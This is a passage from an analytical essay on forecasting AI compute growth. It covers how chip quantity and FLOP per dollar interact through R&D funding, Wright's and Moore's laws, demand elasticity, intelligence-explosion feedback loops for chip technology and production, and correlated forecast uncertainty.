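The unit used to measure quantity can also include the new technology. If N3 wafers are the scarce input and a forecaster counts those, converting an N5 line to N3 counts purely as growth in quantity, even though the extra performance comes from the denser node. Counting EUV passes avoids this problem, because a forecaster can add up passes across nodes and across logic and memory. If the number of EUV machines doubles from about 345 at the end of 2026 to 700 in 2030, and their speed doesn't change, the supply of passes grows about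 1.2-fold a year. That is close to the 1.25-fold growth in chip area that Dean expected after 2027. The supply of passes for AI chips could grow faster if AI chips took a larger share of the machines.

If demand becomes the limit, no choice of input helps, because suppliers would have spare wafers, packaging and memory, and chip output would depend on how many chips buyers wanted.

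## How chip sales, research and learning link the two growth rates

Forecasters often use a split to change one growth rate while keeping the other fixed. If they expect spending on chips to slow, they lower its growth rate and add it to the existing trend in FLOP per dollar. This assumes that FLOP per dollar would improve just as fast if spending slowed. But chip companies pay for research out of sales and learn from making chips, so slower sales could slow that improvement. Buyers also buy more computing when it gets cheaper.

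### If chip spending levels off

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* assumes that FLOP/s per dollar will keep improving 1.4-fold a year after budgets stop growing. A reader objected that each further gain in chip efficiency probably takes exponentially more research, so if spending on chips levelled off, Nvidia's research budget would too, and efficiency gains would fall to almost nothing.

Nesov replied that the trend was a starting point for prediction, not something to be confident in. People had never been good at saying what would keep Moore's law going, Nesov added, yet it had continued. Moore's law originally meant that the number of transistors on a chip of a given price doubles about every two years. Nesov thought that the number of transistors per die had mostly stopped growing but that computing was still getting cheaper, perhaps now because of advanced packaging.

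Predictions that Moore's law will end are common. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* argues that, depending on the measure, it has either stalled already or will soon reach physical limits. Kressel's essay for the OECD, *The end of Moore's Law?*, agrees that transistors are close to their minimum size but calls fears of stagnation in computing power premature. *the pace of progress 4 years later*, which looks back at an earlier forecast, reports that logic circuits are still shrinking, but that the memory built into logic dies will gain less than 20% in density from the 2 nm generation, after a long period with little improvement.

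Nesov's reply relies on a trend that held while research budgets were rising, as Davidson's data show. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computer hardware among the fields that have needed substantially more research labor to keep progressing at the same rate. The trend is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with flat budgets.

Davidson's rule, in which each doubling of cumulative R&D gives *r* doublings of FLOP per dollar, suggests that growth in FLOP per dollar would slow gradually if R&D spending stopped growing. After spending has grown at 5% a year for a long time, the cumulative total equals 20 years of spending at the current rate. A flat budget then adds a twentieth to that total in the first year, a thirtieth a year after ten years and a fortieth after 20. Growth in FLOP per dollar therefore falls by a third in ten years and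 by half in 20.

This would reduce the annual gain in Nesov's forecast from 1.4-fold to 1.25-fold after ten years and 1.18-fold after 20. If the budget for chips stayed flat, another 2,000-fold increase in computing power would take about 42 years instead of 22.

The growth rate fades much faster if the research that matters is newer. If R&D spending has grown 14% a year, as Nvidia's has, all past spending equals only seven years of spending at the current rate. The growth rate would then halve in seven years, and the same 2,000-fold increase would take about 160 years. The reader's objection is therefore stronger if progress depends mainly on AI chip companies than if it depends on the whole semiconductor industry.

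Dean's breakdown suggests that the wider industry matters more than Nvidia. He attributes most of the 1.35-fold annual gain in performance per unit of area to denser transistors (about 1.25-fold a year) and a smaller part to Nvidia's designs (about 1.1-fold). Density depends on research at companies such as TSMC and ASML, whose revenue also comes from phones and other products. The reader accepted that phone sales might fund enough of this research, but expected most future funding to come from AI chips.

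R&D budgets could also stop growing but stay well above their pre-boom level. Suppose cumulative R&D is growing 5% a year when annual R&D doubles and then stays flat. Growth in cumulative R&D would jump to 10% and take ten years to fall back to 5%, so FLOP per dollar would improve faster than before for a decade after budgets stopped growing. Nesov similarly argued that advances in chipmaking take many years, so the effects of the rapid spending growth of 2022–2030 have yet to appear.

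### A toy model of sales and research

A simple model shows how much the link can matter. Let spending on chips grow at a rate *s*, and suppose companies put a constant share of sales into research. After long enough, cumulative R&D also grows at *s*. By Davidson's rule, FLOP per dollar then grows at *r* × *s*, so:

*total growth = s + r × s = (1 + r) × s*

With *r* = 5 and spending growth of 17%, FLOP per dollar grows at 85% and total computing power at 102%. If spending growth falls to 5%, growth in FLOP per dollar falls to 25% and total growth to 30%. A forecaster who changed only the spending rate would subtract 12 points instead of 72 and get 90%. Because these rates are continuously compounded, the forecaster would expect computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.35-fold.

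Spending accounts for one sixth of the growth in both cases, since *s* ÷ (1 + *r*)*s* = 1/6. That share is arithmetically correct but badly understates the effect of spending, because in this model growth in spending also causes the other five sixths.

The full effect takes decades because cumulative R&D responds slowly. The table shows the model's results over time after growth in both annual spending and research slows from 17% to 5%.

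| Years after the slowdown | Growth in cumulative R&D | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% | 74% |
| 5 | 11% | 56% | 61% |
| 10 | 9% | 44% | 49% |
| 20 | 7% | 34% | 39% |
| Eventually | 5% | 25% | 30% |

A forecast that keeps the trend in FLOP per dollar fixed has no error at the moment of the slowdown, an error of 16 points after two years, and an error of 41 points after ten. In practice the trend would hold for longer than the table suggests, because new research takes years to reach chips on sale. The assumption is therefore reasonable for forecasts of a year or two but poor for forecasts of a decade.

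The size of the effect depends on *r*, which is uncertain. With an *r* of 2, the same slowdown eventually reduces total growth from 51% to 15%. This 36-point drop is still three times the 12 points that come directly from spending.

### Learning by doing

Production can improve a technology even without formal research. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an airplane falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Economists often attribute this pattern, known as Wright's law, to learning by doing, in which workers and engineers find better methods as they produce more. Under the generalized form of Moore's law, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced.

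*Wright's law: cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−w)*

*Moore's law: cost = b × e^(−m × years)*

Under Moore's law, a forecaster can change the number of chips without changing the cost trend. Making more chips lowers the cost of each one under Wright's law, however, so faster growth in quantity brings faster growth in FLOP per dollar.

We can rarely tell from past data whether Moore's law or Wright's law is right. If cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate *g*, we can replace it in Wright's law with e^(*g* × years). Cost is then proportional to e^(−*wg* × years), which is Moore's law with *m* = *w* × *g*. For example, if cumulative output doubles every year and cost falls 30% a year, a 30% fall per year and a 30% fall per doubling both fit the data perfectly.

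They disagree only when growth changes. If each doubling of cumulative output now takes two years, a cost of $100 develops like this:

| What lowers cost | Annual fall after the slowdown | Cost after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone (Moore) | 30% | $12 |
| Half time, half output | 23% | $20 |
| Output alone (Wright) | 16% | $34 |

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these laws and several others on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminum to transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of cost and production data. They fitted each law to the data before a given year, forecast later costs, and repeated this for every possible starting year and forecast length.

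Wright's law gave the best forecasts, though Moore's law did only slightly worse, mainly at long range. A third law, in which cost depends on annual rather than cumulative output, did only slightly worse at short range. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that economies of scale matter as well as learning. The difference would matter in a forecast of falling sales, because a company that makes less keeps what it has learned but loses economies of scale.

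The laws nearly tied because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the *w* that Nagy and colleagues measured for each technology was close to *m* ÷ *g*. Their database had too few technologies with other production patterns to tell the laws apart. They suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, since information technologies had improved faster than exponentially over such periods.

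AI chip sales surged in 2023 and then slowed. This uneven growth could eventually make them a good test, but the record is still short, and chip prices reflect Nvidia's margins as well as its costs.

Evidence from other measures of effort is also inconclusive. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports an earlier finding that technologies keep improving exponentially even when the number of patents does not grow exponentially, and suggests that progress may not depend on effort. But patents measure effort poorly, because companies can spend more on each patented idea or keep manufacturing improvements secret.

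### Cheaper computing and demand

Lower prices also raise output, because people buy more, and this makes learning look stronger than it is. Suppose the price of computing falls 20% a year for reasons unrelated to output, with all rates in logarithms. Each 1% fall in price raises the amount people buy by 1.5%, and demand also grows 10% a year for other reasons. Output then grows at 10% + 1.5 × 20% = 40% a year. An analyst who fits Wright's law finds a *w* of 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 and concludes that each doubling of output lowers cost by 29%, even though output has no effect on cost in this example.

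Nordhaus shows in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that this is a general statistical problem. Data on cost and output can't separate learning from outside progress without further assumptions, and estimates of learning will usually be too high. Forecasters who use such estimates will overestimate how much building more lowers costs.

Wartime data help avoid this problem because armies buy weapons out of need, not because prices have fallen. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses data on US military production in the Second World War, when output also didn't follow a steady trend. It finds that growing experience and progress over time contributed about equally to lower costs.

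If chips behaved the same way, the middle row of the table above would apply, and holding FLOP per dollar fixed would capture the part of its change that depends on time, about half, and miss the half that depends on output. But we can't assume the same proportions for chips, because a shipyard that has never built a freighter has more to learn from building a hundred than TSMC has from making another hundred thousand wafers on a mature node.

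Demand affects the spending split directly. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases of computing rise when its price falls by 1%, and let *n* be growth in demand for other reasons. The amount of computing people buy grows at *n* + ε × *g*(FLOP per dollar). Spending grows more slowly than that because each unit costs less:

*g(spending) = n + (ε − 1) × g(FLOP per dollar)*

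Progress in chips leaves spending unchanged only when ε is exactly 1. At an ε of 1.5, growth of 34% in FLOP per dollar adds 17 percentage points to spending growth. At 0.5, it subtracts 17 points, because buyers get the computing they want for less money. When memory or packaging limits output, buyers can't get more chips right away, so their demand raises prices instead.

Combining this with the toy model closes the loop. Cheaper computing raises sales, sales pay for research, and research makes computing cheaper. Spending then grows at:

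*s = n ÷ (1 − (ε − 1) × r)*

With *r* = 5 and *n* = 5%, an ε of 1 gives the same 30% total growth as before. Raising ε to 1.1 doubles spending growth to 10% and total growth to 60%. At 1.2 the denominator reaches zero, and growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it. Nobody knows the elasticity for AI computing precisely enough to tell these cases apart. It is as hard to measure as learning, because both depend on how price and quantity move together.

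### Separate loops for chip technology and chip production

The best argument for keeping the two rates apart is that different people, machines and physical limits govern them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, make this separation for a future in which AI does the work of improving AI. Writing for the research organization Forethought, they describe one feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots make more of them. (A third loop covers AI software.)

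| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | All research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | All labor for building and running chip factories, including mining and transport |
| Main delays | Months to bring new technology into factories, and many months to make the chips | Years to build new fabs |
| Room for growth | About 6 orders of magnitude | About 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |
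| Odds that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | About 65% | About 80% |

The delays differ because a factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, while building more factories takes years. A new design still needs time to have much effect on total computing power. If the stock of chips doubles every 12 months, factories need about a year to make as much computing power as already exists.

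Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over chip research before chip production, since research is mostly thinking and production needs advanced robots. Chip research would still be harder to automate than software, because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another inside chip companies and researchers have to test their ideas in physical experiments.

Chip technology and chip production also face different physical limits. Chip technology can improve by six orders of magnitude before it reaches Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit of information. Current kinds of chips can achieve only about two of those six. Production can grow about 100,000-fold before it runs out of energy on Earth, though capturing all of the sun's output would allow another nine orders of magnitude.

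Dean's figures imply that computing per watt has recently grown about 1.2-fold a year and the total wattage of new AI chips about 1.8-fold. If both rates continued, production would reach the limit for energy on Earth in around 20 years, and chip technology would reach Landauer's limit in about 70. Neither rate is likely to last that long, but a forecaster who tracked only total computing power would miss that production has much less time left to grow than chip technology.

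#### How the odds were estimated

The odds depend on whether doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output. If it does, each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from the *r* of about 5 for chip research. They reduce it to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs. They then double it to 6 because better hardware lets developers train more capable AI as well as run more copies of it. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because ideas get harder to find, and somewhat further because experts think current chip technology is nearing its limits.

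The result is well above 1, but it depends on a starting value that was also well above 1. If that value should be 2, as Nvidia's R&D record suggests, the same steps give only 1.6 before the last reduction, which leaves little room for error.

The argument about production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in robot technology raises output further. Scarce raw materials could reduce these gains, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Neither probability accounts for human obstacles such as regulation.

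#### Where the loops meet

Even this separation isn't complete. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that research on chip technology could also raise the quantity of chips, because better manufacturing processes let the same fabs make more of them, for example by improving yields. They count this gain in the technology loop because research causes it, but in data on chip sales it would appear as more chips.

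Making more chips can also improve chip technology, because more chips can run more AI researchers, who then design better chips. Two feedback loops may therefore accelerate together even if each would slow down on its own. Davidson and colleagues add up the loops' *r* values, so two loops that would each slow down with an *r* of 0.6 have a combined *r* of 1.2, which is enough to accelerate.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the link from sales to research. Its model has a technological loop, in which progress in one research field helps the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation with fully automated software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, the model takes less than six years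 to reach a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite growth.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that delays matter more than such models suggest. The usual equations let each improvement speed up the next one immediately. In practice each round of improvement takes time, and Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless that time shrinks rapidly toward zero. If a round of chip improvement always took a year, computing power could double in the first year, quadruple in the second and grow eightfold in the third, but it would still be finite at every date. The time needed to equip factories and process wafers therefore limits how explosive growth in computing power can be, even when *r* is well above 1.

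### Forecast ranges when the rates move together

Links between the two growth rates change the range of a forecast even when they leave its central estimate alone. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two logarithmic growth rates and ρ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of total growth is:

*σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)*

Take Dean's central rates of 1.65-fold for chip area and 1.35-fold for performance per unit of area. Suppose each logarithmic rate is uncertain by 10 percentage points (one standard deviation), and whatever rate turns out to be right lasts for five years. The central forecast is 55-fold growth in compute production. The range around it depends on the correlation:

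| Correlation between the rates | 90% range for growth over five years |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 24- to 125-fold |
| 0 | 17- to 175-fold |
| 0.5 | 13- to 228-fold |
| 1 | 11- to 284-fold |

Over long periods the two growth rates are probably positively correlated, because strong demand for AI pays for both fabs and research, and weak demand would hurt both. Another reason, which Davidson and colleagues give in their discussion of *r*, is that both chip loops are weaker if extra computing power doesn't make AI much more intelligent. They conclude that very fast acceleration and no acceleration are both more plausible than if the loops were independent.

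Davidson and colleagues give the software loop a 50% chance of causing acceleration by itself and the chip technology loop a 65% chance. If these chances were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one loop would succeed, and the loops' combined effect could only raise the chance of acceleration. Their estimate for the loops together is lower, at about 75%.

Agreement between a forecast based on past output (Wright's law) and one based on time (Moore's law) is only slightly reassuring, because the two tend to have similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods across many technologies and found that, in the vast majority of cases, their forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. If two equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the typical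 error by less than 3%, compared with 29% if the errors were independent.

The two growth rates can move in opposite directions over a single year. More chips accounted for nearly all of Nvidia's growth in 2024, and better chips accounted for most of it in 2025, yet total growth was similar in both years. A forecaster who treats the two rates as independent will probably give a range that is too wide for next year and too narrow for ten years from now.
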